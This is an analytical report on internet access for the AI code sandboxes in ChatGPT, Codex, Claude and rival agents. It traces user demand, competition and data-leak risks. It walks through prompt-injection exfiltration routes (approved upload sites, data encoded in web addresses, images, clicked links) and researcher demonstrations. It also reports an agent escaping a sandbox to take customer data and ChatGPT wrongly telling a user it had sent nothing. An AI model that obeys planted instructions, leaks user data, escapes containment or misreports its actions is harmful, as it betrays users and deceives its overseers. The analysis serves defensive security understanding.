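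In autumn 2025, a user complained in *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist* that even on its loosest setting, Codex could contact common package registries but refused every custom domain. The post received one like, and some of its details are doubtful. The user claimed that the list hadn't changed "for years", but Codex had launched only that May. The user also described enabling access through an environment variable, a value stored in the container, whereas Codex has a menu for this, so the problem may have been a mistake in the setup.

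The post is better evidence of what the user wanted. The user asked OpenAI to allow full access or, failing that, to set up a process for approving extra domains. So even someone who complained that "unrestricted" access was too limited would have accepted a longer allowlist.

### What ChatGPT could do without connecting its code

By January 2026 ChatGPT could install packages, download files from the web and run code in ten more programming languages, but that code still couldn't contact outside websites. Willison found that the new features worked on both free and paid accounts. He couldn't find any documentation for them, so many users probably didn't know they existed.

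OpenAI could therefore meet most of the demand for packages and current data while keeping the code offline. These two needs have the clearest evidence behind them, and neither required open internet access. For most packages, users did not even need an allowlist.

Package mirrors were not a new idea, though OpenAI might have needed time to make one work for so many users. The container's settings refer to Artifactory, a commercial product that companies use to store and distribute packages internally.

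A mirror and a download tool wouldn't have helped the developer whose payment service had changed or the manager with a thousand stock records. Each needs to connect to a particular site, and OpenAI can't know in advance which one. This is a good reason to let users add domains to an allowlist.

The case for unrestricted access depends on tasks where the user can't name the sites in advance. A link checker, for example, has to contact whatever sites a page links to, so it needs access to every domain, though it could work with only GET and HEAD requests. An open connection also covers needs that nobody foresaw and saves users from having to work out which domains to add. However, none of the forum users described a task that required access to every site.

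OpenAI later offered broader access to people who wanted ChatGPT to complete larger tasks. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) lists code execution with internet access among the features that paying subscribers get in ChatGPT Work but not in ordinary chats.

### When the mirror stopped working

In July 2026 a user reported in *Package installation broken in ChatGPT containers* that every request to the mirror was failing. Two other people reported the same fault, and one said it had brought their project to a halt. Two of them went back to preparing packages on their own computers and uploading them, much as Willison had done in 2023. One also had ChatGPT check every hour whether the mirror was working again.

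The trouble continued into August for at least one user. *ChatGPT container internal npm registry changed from HTTP 503 to HTTP 404* (2026) describes tests on 2 August in which the mirror returned a different error but still supplied no JavaScript packages. The user's project worked outside ChatGPT, but the user didn't claim the fault affected everyone. Neither thread records a fix.

The August user also tried to install packages from the public npm registry, but the container couldn't connect to it. When a mirror is the only source of packages, a single fault can stop all installation. An allowlist that included npm would have given the user a second source, if the proxy enforcing the list was still working. This is a reasonable argument for giving people who depend on package installation every day a little more access than a mirror allows.

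## What part competition between providers played

OpenAI gave Codex internet access in June 2025, when several other companies already had coding agents that could go online. A company in that position might loosen its limits because it fears losing customers, whether or not it has solved the security problems. The effect of competition is hard to separate from that of user demand, since people often ask one company for a feature they have seen another offer.

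### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence that competition mattered would be a statement from OpenAI or Anthropic that it had changed a network setting because of a rival, or reporting on how its managers made the decision. OpenAI said it gave Codex internet access because of user feedback and the tasks that access made possible. But companies rarely credit competitors in public, so competition may also have played a part.

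A close match between products is moderate evidence of competition, especially if the second company copies an unusual detail. For example, Google (2025) announced on 20 June that its coding agent, Jules, would read AGENTS.md, a file in which developers leave instructions for an agent. Codex had supported a file of the same name since its launch five weeks earlier. The shared name is unlikely to be a coincidence, but Google also had a practical reason to copy it, because developers who use both agents then need only one file.

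Timing alone is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to a rival, because AI companies launch products so often. If rivals' launches came at random, on average once every two weeks, the chance of at least one in any 30-day period would be 1 − e^(−30/14), or about 88%. Most changes OpenAI made would then follow a rival's launch within 30 days, even if the two were unrelated.

### Rival coding agents in 2025

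Four other hosted coding agents were available by the summer of 2025. Like Codex, each could work on a copy of a developer's project and propose changes.

| Agent | Launch | Default network access |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition's Devin | Announced March 2024, general release December 2024 | Cognition strongly recommends internet access where customers host the agent's workspace |
| Cursor's background agents, now called cloud agents | Preview in May 2025 | Open |
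| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Preview in May 2025 | Firewall with a recommended allowlist |
| Google's Jules | Public beta in May 2025 | Internet access |
| OpenAI's Codex | 16 May 2025 | None after the setup phase |

Google's *FAQ* for Jules states that code runs in a virtual machine "with internet access" and that users are responsible for the code they run. It advises them to keep passwords out of their projects and to be careful with other people's packages. Cursor's *Security & Network* warns more specifically that its cloud agents run every terminal command without asking, so an attacker could trick one into uploading code to a malicious website. It refers customers to OpenAI's Codex documentation for more about this risk. Cursor and OpenAI therefore agree about the risk, but Cursor leaves internet access on by default and OpenAI leaves it off.

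Cognition recommends internet access for companies that run Devin's workspace on their own systems, so that Devin can work fully. This recommendation doesn't establish the default for everyone else.

Some of this documentation dates from 2026, so the defaults may have been different when the agents launched. Google's page still describes Jules as a public beta, which ended in August 2025, suggesting that at least part of the text is from that summer. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), published on 15 July, announced that customers could now use a settings page to add sites to the allowlist, remove GitHub's recommended list or turn the firewall off.

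Compared with these agents, Codex was unusual in launching without internet access. Copilot's agent was the most similar, but it could contact the sites on GitHub's list while it worked.

There is only weak evidence that rivals caused OpenAI to allow Codex internet access 18 days after launch. Copilot's agent and the public version of Jules both appeared within days of Codex, so they may have made OpenAI hurry. They can't have given it the idea, because the Codex team already hoped on launch day to allow some access later. Devin is more likely to have been an earlier influence, because Cognition had already been selling it for months.

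### Rivals copied the controls too

OpenAI and GitHub did not open their defaults to match Cursor and Google, so competition did not simply push every company towards the fewest restrictions. OpenAI still keeps the agent's internet access off by default for Codex cloud tasks, and in August 2026 GitHub's *Customize the firewall* still described a firewall and recommended allowlist that are on unless a customer changes them.

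The companies came to offer similar choices. Anthropic launched its own hosted coding agent in October 2025, and Willison's *Claude Code for web* describes environments that a user could lock down fully, restrict to an allowlist or open to every domain. OpenAI's Codex had offered much the same choice since June. Amazon's agent, Kiro, has a setting for approved package sources and similar sites. According to Kiro's *Internet Access*, the setting is called "Common dependencies", the name OpenAI uses for its preset list. This is moderate evidence that Amazon borrowed from OpenAI, although the phrase is ordinary enough that the two companies could have chosen it separately.

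The companies with looser defaults also offer ways to tighten them. Cursor's customers can restrict an agent to an allowlist, and administrators of its Enterprise plan can stop employees from changing the setting. Cognition's *Security profiles* describes a restricted mode in which Devin can ask for access when it needs a blocked site. If the user approves, Devin can contact that site for the rest of the session, an option that Codex's cloud settings don't offer.

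Competition probably encouraged providers to offer controls on internet access as well as the access itself. A bank choosing between two coding agents may reject the one it can't restrict, so a provider can lose business by not offering controls.

### Did reviewers mark Codex down?

Some early users complained about Codex's lack of internet access. Zack Proser, a software developer who had used Codex for about three days, listed internet access among the things he was waiting for OpenAI to improve. He wrote in *OpenAI Codex Hands-on Review* that he understood the security reasons for the restriction. But Codex couldn't install a newer version of a package to fix a dependency problem, even when he asked it to, so he still had to download the project and fix it himself.

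Two people made a related complaint in *OpenAI Codex hands-on review* (2025), a discussion of his review on the forum Hacker News. One had upgraded to ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan just to try Codex and was planning to downgrade. This user found Codex's isolation limiting because o3, the model from which OpenAI had developed Codex's model, was so good at web research in ordinary ChatGPT. The other wrote that the lack of search "cripples some cases where O3 seems incredible".

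None of the three said they preferred a rival because it had internet access. The person planning to downgrade compared Codex with Claude, but on response time. Proser and the forum users had many other complaints, including tasks that failed without explanation and proposed changes that were hard to revise. For one developer, the "showstopper" was that Codex couldn't run the extra containers his tests needed.

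Other reviewers didn't treat isolation as a fault. Every's launch-day review, *Vibe Check*, criticised Codex for handling follow-up requests badly and for its limited connections to GitHub and Slack. It came closest to discussing access when it noted that Codex, unlike Devin, had no browser for testing the software it had written. Willison (2025) mentioned the disconnected sandbox without complaint, and DeepLearning.AI's *Your Robot Dev Team* presented it as a way to keep agents from compromising security.

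These reviews show that isolation annoyed some of the people most likely to pay for Codex, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI was losing customers over it. The best sign that internet access could win customers came after OpenAI had added it. The forum user whose setting had disappeared called internet access the only reason to use Codex over other products.

Competition explains even less about the network access of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched that July. OpenAI limited the terminal's access to images and certain datasets, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to match Jules or Cursor. Competition may still have affected when OpenAI released the agent or what else it could do.

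### When Claude's sandbox overtook ChatGPT's

In September 2025, ChatGPT users could see that Claude's code sandbox was able to install packages and copy projects from GitHub, while ChatGPT's ordinary code tool could do neither. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the best coding model in the world* (2025), Willison called Claude's version "more powerful than ChatGPT's equivalent" for this reason. He began his most ambitious experiment by asking Claude to fetch one of his projects from GitHub and run its tests.

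OpenAI had offered hosted code execution in ChatGPT since 2023, so there is moderate evidence that Anthropic built its sandbox partly to catch up. The evidence that competition led Anthropic to give the sandbox internet access is weaker. Anthropic could have matched ChatGPT's tool without internet access, and it said it added the connection so that Claude could do more. It may also have hoped to beat ChatGPT, but that could be true of any improvement a company makes.

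OpenAI took up to four and a half months to respond, if it was responding. In January 2026, Willison found that ChatGPT could install packages and run Bash commands directly. Bash, the standard shell on most Linux systems, lets an agent use almost any other software in the container. Willison noted that Anthropic had built Claude's sandbox around Bash instead of just Python, and wrote that OpenAI seemed to "have now done the same thing".

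He also thought the restriction on which addresses ChatGPT's new download tool would accept resembled the rule in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, it seems to have copied this safety measure along with the new abilities.

This is the strongest case for matching in the sequence, and the evidence is moderate. OpenAI added several features together, within months of Anthropic releasing similar ones. But OpenAI didn't need Anthropic to show it how to use Bash. Willison traced the lesson to coding agents in general, including OpenAI's own Codex command-line program, and Codex's cloud version had been able to install packages during a task since June. OpenAI also released the features without documenting them, which is odd if it was trying to stop customers from leaving for Claude.

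OpenAI's choice of network setting is another reason to doubt how much competition mattered. Competition might explain why OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to install packages, but the company met that need with an internal mirror instead of copying Claude's allowlist.

### Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 for people who wanted an agent to work with their files but didn't write software. According to Willison, it could send web traffic only to a specific list of domains by default. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work almost six months later, on 9 July. It was also designed to complete whole tasks, such as preparing a presentation or a regular business report.

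Many journalists described the launch of ChatGPT Work as a move against rivals. Gulf Times ran a Reuters report under the headline *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, adding to competition for professional AI tools* (2026), and Revell used similar language in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* (2026). Chen's *OpenAI pushes deeper into AI agents as Cursor joins intensifying enterprise race* (2026) named Anthropic and Cursor as competitors. The Hungarian technology site HWSW titled its article *Megjött az OpenAI válasza a Claude Coworkre* (2026), which means "OpenAI's answer to Claude Cowork has arrived".

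These headlines are evidence that the products competed for the same customers, but they don't establish why OpenAI built ChatGPT Work. Some of the coverage points to a longer history. HWSW reported that OpenAI's plan to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser had been known since early in the year. *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (Bonifacic, 2026) called the result OpenAI's "long-awaited super app". Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* traced it to several existing products, including Codex's original cloud agent and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI began developing those products before Cowork existed.

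The two products also differed in where they ran code. At launch, Cowork used a virtual machine on the user's own Mac. ChatGPT Work has a desktop version that can use local files, but on the web and on phones it runs in the cloud, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026). Of these, only the cloud version of ChatGPT Work is hosted code execution.

Willison reviewed that version on 30 August and found that its code could "talk to the rest of the internet". Users can restrict it to a list of domains, but he wrote that the default "appears to be open to all". Code in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation still couldn't contact outside websites, and the package installation he had found in January no longer worked for him there. He contrasted ChatGPT Work with Claude's hosted sandbox, which had kept its very short allowlist.

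OpenAI therefore went far beyond what it needed to match either Cowork or Claude's sandbox. The tasks it advertised don't explain the open default either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* suggests having ChatGPT review new Slack messages each week or check websites and dashboards each morning. ChatGPT Work's connectors and browser can do most of that without giving code an open connection.

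There is moderate evidence that competition helped bring about ChatGPT Work as a product, but only weak evidence that it determined the network default. OpenAI may have chosen open access to outdo Anthropic, but a narrow allowlist could have been explained just as easily as an attempt to match Anthropic. Rivalry could therefore explain almost any loosening of network access.

### Could better models explain the change?

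Providers may also have reached similar designs independently because their models had become better at using an internet connection. The first Code Interpreter mostly wrote short programs to analyse a file. By 2025 an agent could work for half an hour, run dozens of commands, read the errors and decide what to try next. Such an agent can make much better use of a package registry or documentation.

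Suppose a task needs ten online steps, such as finding the right package, installing it and correcting the code when a test fails. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all ten in about 11% of attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds in about 82%. A fairly modest improvement at each step can therefore make internet access useful often enough for users to depend on it.

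The complaints about Codex fit this explanation. The Hacker News users wanted it to have web access because they had seen how well o3 used the web elsewhere. Willison wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released three weeks after Claude's file creation feature, "absolutely shines" at using the sandbox. Anthropic also cited how much more agents could do when it later argued for giving them more access.

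Better models explain why so many companies connected their agents to the internet at around the same time, even if none copied another. Competition may still have mattered indirectly, since the companies were competing to build those models.

Model ability can't account for the different defaults. In May 2025 Google, GitHub and OpenAI all had capable coding models, yet Jules launched with internet access, Copilot with a firewall and Codex offline. Even within ChatGPT, access differed between products that used the same models. In August 2026 subscribers could use GPT-5.6 models in both ordinary chats and ChatGPT Work, but only code in ChatGPT Work could reach the internet. OpenAI had evidently decided that the two products should have different limits. It may have to revisit that decision soon, because its president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed that the products will merge by the end of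 2026, according to Latent Space.

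## Whether limits and warnings prevent data leaks

Providers now offer similar controls over internet access, but the five network settings differ in how well they protect data. Following one attack through each setting shows these differences.

Suppose a user uploads a confidential contract and asks an assistant to compare it with advice on a public web page. The page contains hidden instructions to send the contract to a stranger. The assistant reads the page with its browsing tool, which works outside the sandbox. It then follows the instructions by writing a program to send the contract and running it in the sandbox.

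The assistant already has private data and has read untrusted content, which are two of the three conditions of the lethal trifecta. The sandbox's network setting can affect only the third, a way to send the data out.

| Setting for the code | Effect on the way out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Removed for the code | The assistant's other tools, and any flaw in the isolation |
| Internal package mirror | Removed for the code, if the mirror only supplies packages | The same, plus the chance of a malicious package |
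| Allowlist | Weakened, because the attacker must collect the contract through an approved site | Approved sites where strangers can receive data |
| GET requests only, to any site | Weakened, because the program can't upload the contract as a file | Web addresses that contain the text |
| Open access | Unchanged | Every route, unless the model or a monitor stops the program |

A package mirror brings a little more untrusted content into the sandbox, since strangers wrote the packages. A malicious package could read the contract but couldn't send it anywhere.

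Whether an allowlist is safer than a GET-only rule depends on which sites are on the list. A rule that allows GET requests to any site lets the program contact the attacker's own server. An allowlist prevents that, but it may include a site that accepts uploads from anyone. Using both is safer than using either alone, because the attacker then needs an approved site that lets the attacker see the requests it receives.

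None of the five settings removes the hidden instructions. Even with the code offline, they could cause the assistant to misreport the contract's terms.

### What an allowlist can't check

A proxy that enforces an allowlist checks a request's destination but not its purpose. If the list includes a code-hosting site, a program can download a package from that site or upload a user's contract to an attacker's account there, and the proxy allows both. Data can therefore leak through any approved site where an attacker can receive uploads, and Codex's preset includes several sites where anyone can open an account.

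A read-only mirror protects against leaks better than direct access to the public registry, even if it supplies the same packages. The provider runs the server, and outsiders have no accounts on it and can't see what the sandbox requests. An attacker might get a package into the mirror by publishing it in the public registry, but would have no way to collect data the sandbox sent to the mirror.

Anthropic's setting for package managers is named for a purpose, installing software, but the proxy can enforce only a list of destinations. In October 2025, *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that Claude could leak a user's files through one of the approved sites. Anthropic first rejected this report and later accepted it as valid. The blog warned that users might wrongly assume the default setting was secure.

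The blog also proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's own Anthropic account. This rule would check who receives the data as well as which site it goes to. Anthropic could apply it fairly easily to its own services, but it would be much harder to apply to GitHub, where Claude has good reasons to download other people's projects.

Other lists have had similar gaps. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his blog, describes several that researchers found:

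- In September 2025, Noma Security found that Salesforce's AI agent could leak customer data through a trusted domain that had expired. Salesforce corrected its list and added a new control on outgoing links.
- In November 2025, PromptArmor found that Google's coding tool Antigravity could leak passwords and code through a site on its default allowlist. Google listed such leaks as a known issue that it was working to fix.
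- In January 2026, PromptArmor found that Claude Cowork could leak files through an approved site. Anthropic later revised some of its designs after leaks along permitted routes.

The Salesforce case shows that a list can become less safe without anyone editing it. A domain may expire, or a site may add a feature that lets strangers store data, so a list that was safe when approved needs checking again later.

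### Why GET requests can still leak data

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that limiting ChatGPT's browsing tool to GET requests reduced some risks without eliminating them. It didn't list the remaining risks, but there are at least three.

A program can leak data by hiding it in the web addresses it requests, and limits on address length are only a modest obstacle. If each address holds 2,000 characters, a program could send a 30,000-character contract in about 15 requests within seconds. A monitor might notice a burst of long, unusual addresses, but the GET-only rule would allow them.

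A model that can only fetch pages can still read hostile ones. Some websites also take an action when they receive a GET request, even though such requests are meant only to fetch something. For example, opening an unsubscribe link may immediately remove someone from a mailing list.

Willison points out that loading an image is also a web request, so it can carry stolen information. A link in the assistant's answer can do the same if the user clicks it. The click sends the request from the user's own browser, so limits on the sandbox don't apply.

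A stricter rule limits the exact addresses a tool may open. ChatGPT's download tool and Claude's tool for fetching web pages both have such a rule. Claude's tool accepts addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. If an attacker instructs the model to add private data to an address, the request should fail because the new address hasn't appeared before.

In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a website could get around Claude's rule and learn a user's name, home city and employer. According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already found the problem, and it closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. The change made Claude safer but less useful, because following links is an ordinary part of research.

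### An offline program in a connected assistant

If the sandbox in the contract example has no internet access, the program fails. But the hidden instructions could still direct the assistant to leak the contract without code, by pasting it into a web form or attaching it to an email. ChatGPT agent did worst at resisting data theft in tests of its visual browser, where the limits on its terminal didn't apply.

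Anthropic tells organisations that turning off the sandbox's network access "eliminates this risk entirely", meaning the risk that Claude might send data to outside servers. On the same page, it says that MCP connections can communicate regardless of the network setting. The first statement is reasonable as a description of the sandbox, but an administrator could easily read it as a promise about everything Claude does.

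An assistant that browses the web can leak private data even if no email account is connected to it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that a web page could make xAI's Grok reveal users' chats and other personal information. The researcher who found the attack had told xAI in June, and Grok was still leaking data when the report appeared.

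The isolation around the code can also fail. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* showed that private conversations and uploaded files could leak from ChatGPT's supposedly offline code sandbox. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February.

This was a serious failure, because OpenAI had presented the sandbox as unable to contact the internet. "No access" describes how a provider intends the sandbox to work, and customers can do little to check it. Isolation is still useful, though, because the leak depended on a flaw that OpenAI could fix for everyone at once. With open access, the program in the contract example can leak data without any flaw in the network controls, because it is using the connection as designed.

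### Demonstrations and documented losses

All the leaks described so far were demonstrations by researchers, who tried their attacks on their own accounts or test data and usually told the provider. Willison listed 14 such cases from April 2023 to February 2025, involving products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. Providers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken.

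Demonstrations are good evidence that a defence can fail, but they don't show how often criminals exploit the same weaknesses. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the ChatGPT sandbox leak maliciously.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for real prompt injection attacks. Its researchers searched an archive of the public web, whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages, for phrases common in prompt injections. They used Gemini to judge the intent of each suspicious passage, then checked the results by hand. Many of the instructions they found were pranks or attempts to make assistants recommend a business.

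Only a few of the injections Google found were attempts to steal data, and these were fairly crude. Google didn't find significant use of the more advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025. However, malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected them to keep increasing as assistants became more capable and attacks cheaper.

Google's search is the best evidence here on how common these attacks were, but the archive it searched leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. It also can't contain the private emails and shared documents in which an attacker might target a particular company. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools to target AI agents in this way.

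The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alibaba's cloud service had instructed AI agents to hand over information about their users' computers and their tasks. Alibaba said this was a measure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop. There was no evidence that any agent had complied.

The Alibaba case shows another weakness of allowlists. An agent that manages servers on Alibaba Cloud needs to contact Alibaba Cloud, so even a careful developer would have approved the site that the instructions came from. The developer who reported them found that the connection was genuine.

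AI agents were the intruders in two confirmed or reported breaches in autumn 2026. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) described an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that an agent had left a researcher's test environment in October and taken customer records from the software company WorkOS. The WorkOS breach supports OpenAI's early worry about side effects on other people, but neither case involved hidden instructions that turned an assistant against its own user.

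No public report up to early December 2026 appears to document a criminal stealing a user's files through the hosted code sandbox in ChatGPT, Codex or Claude. This is somewhat reassuring, given how many people use these products and how long the basic attack has been public, but victims can't expect to notice a theft. A stolen contract stays in the user's account, and the assistant may still produce a good comparison. If a competitor later seems to know the terms, the user has little reason to suspect a web page that the assistant read months earlier.

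Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and worried that people might not take the risk seriously until that happened. The lack of known losses weakens the case for making everyone work offline, but it is little evidence of how well the protections would withstand a determined criminal.

### Can users catch a leak?

Providers warn users before they connect an agent to the internet and advise them to monitor the agent afterwards. In February 2026, OpenAI began putting a standard "Elevated Risk" label on certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. Codex's network settings show the label with an explanation of the risks and of when internet access is appropriate, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

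Someone who sees a label like this may decide to leave a confidential project offline, but the label has no effect once the connection is on and the agent reads a hostile page. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature when security has improved enough for general use, so the label also means OpenAI doesn't yet consider its protections for that feature sufficient.

Watching the agent requires more of the user, and Willison had criticised Anthropic for relying on it. In August 2026 Anthropic published some evidence of how badly it can work, from a study of 1,053 paid developers using Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

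The developers may have been less careful than they would have been with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action is safe to run. But the developers could presumably read commands, and the session stopped to ask them a direct question. Many people using Claude's file creation would have neither advantage.

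Asking the assistant what happened may not help either. In Check Point Research's demonstration, ChatGPT told the user it had not sent an uploaded medical file anywhere, although the researchers' server had received information from the file. The model treated the sandbox as offline, so it did not describe the program's activity as a transfer.

Anthropic reported that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions in its study, many more than the developers blocked. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode.

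This result is impressive, particularly as Anthropic hadn't seen the attacks beforehand. But the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If attempts within a scenario nearly always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 72 tests, and the rate could be as high as about 4%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who studies the defences and invents a new kind of attack.

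Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that auto mode could catch a malicious package that looked like a normal part of a project. He concluded that agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A sandbox with a restricted network follows the same principle.

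### What administrators can do

An administrator can decide on network access once, without the pressure of an unfinished task. If a law firm's administrator turns it off for Claude's sandbox, an employee in a hurry can't turn it back on. Claude and ChatGPT also let organisations restrict which outside services people connect.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for a security setting the company introduced in 2026, helps administrators judge those services by whether an attacker could see the result of an action. Adding a note to an employee's private calendar may be fairly safe because only colleagues can read it. Posting a comment on a public website is much riskier because an attacker could read any stolen data it contains.

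OpenAI classes any use of an untrusted app as high risk, along with actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see the results. It classes reading from a trusted app as medium risk and has no low-risk category. Reading doesn't usually send data to an attacker, but it can bring more private data into the conversation, which another tool could then leak.

These controls depend on the administrator understanding how the tools work together. In the contract example, the administrator might have turned off the sandbox's network but left an email connector on because employees needed it. The documentation can also mislead administrators. Anthropic's, for example, contradicts itself about the Team default. Activity logs help an organisation investigate a leak, but only after the data has gone. Individual subscribers have no administrator, so they depend on the provider's defaults and their own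 judgement.

### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise and its education and healthcare versions. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal and small business accounts. Individuals can turn it on in their security settings, and administrators can assign it to employees.

Like the offline sandbox, the mode limits internet access, but it covers much more of the assistant. ChatGPT's ordinary data analysis code was already supposed to have no internet access, so most of the changes affect other features.

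| Feature | What Lockdown Mode blocks | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Live pages | Stored copies, which may be out of date |
| Images | Retrieving images from the web, and sometimes displaying images in answers | Uploading and generating images |
| File downloads | Fetching files for data analysis | Analysing files the user uploads |
| Canvas | Network access for code | Canvas without network access |
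| Deep research and agent mode | The whole feature | Nothing |

On personal accounts, the mode also blocks any live access to connected services, or actions in them, that conflicts with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators still choose which apps people can use.

In the contract example, ChatGPT could read a stored copy of the web page, which might contain the hidden instructions. Even if the model followed them, it couldn't open a live address, load an image from the attacker's site or hand the task to agent mode. The contract probably wouldn't leak unless a connected app could send it out. The comparison might still be wrong, because OpenAI acknowledges that these restrictions don't stop injected instructions from affecting an answer.

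This protection is stronger than a warning or a monitor because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. OpenAI wrote that it disables some features entirely when it "can't provide strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". Those features are available in ChatGPT's ordinary settings, so users don't have that guarantee there. Willison welcomed the mode but also concluded that the defaults don't robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attacker.

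In February, OpenAI described the mode as "not necessary for most users" and intended for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It also wrote that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. Both statements can be true if most people are unlikely to be attacked, and ordinary ChatGPT has other defences, including monitoring and checks on web addresses.

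Fame is a poor guide to who needs the mode, though. An attacker who plants instructions on a public web page may be willing to steal from anyone whose assistant reads it, and someone who isn't famous may still upload medical letters or a divorce settlement. OpenAI moved towards this view in June, when it also recommended the mode for times when users are willing to give up some features for stricter protection.

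Individuals can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so someone who needs a live web page for one question can keep the protection in other chats. But people will be most tempted to turn it off when a task needs the web, and some of those tasks will involve a confidential file. In a managed workspace, the restriction takes priority even if another of the employee's roles would allow the feature.

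Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer could turn the mode on for ChatGPT and still have a Codex project with unrestricted internet access. OpenAI says this on the help page but doesn't mention ChatGPT Work, whose code Willison found could contact the whole internet by default.
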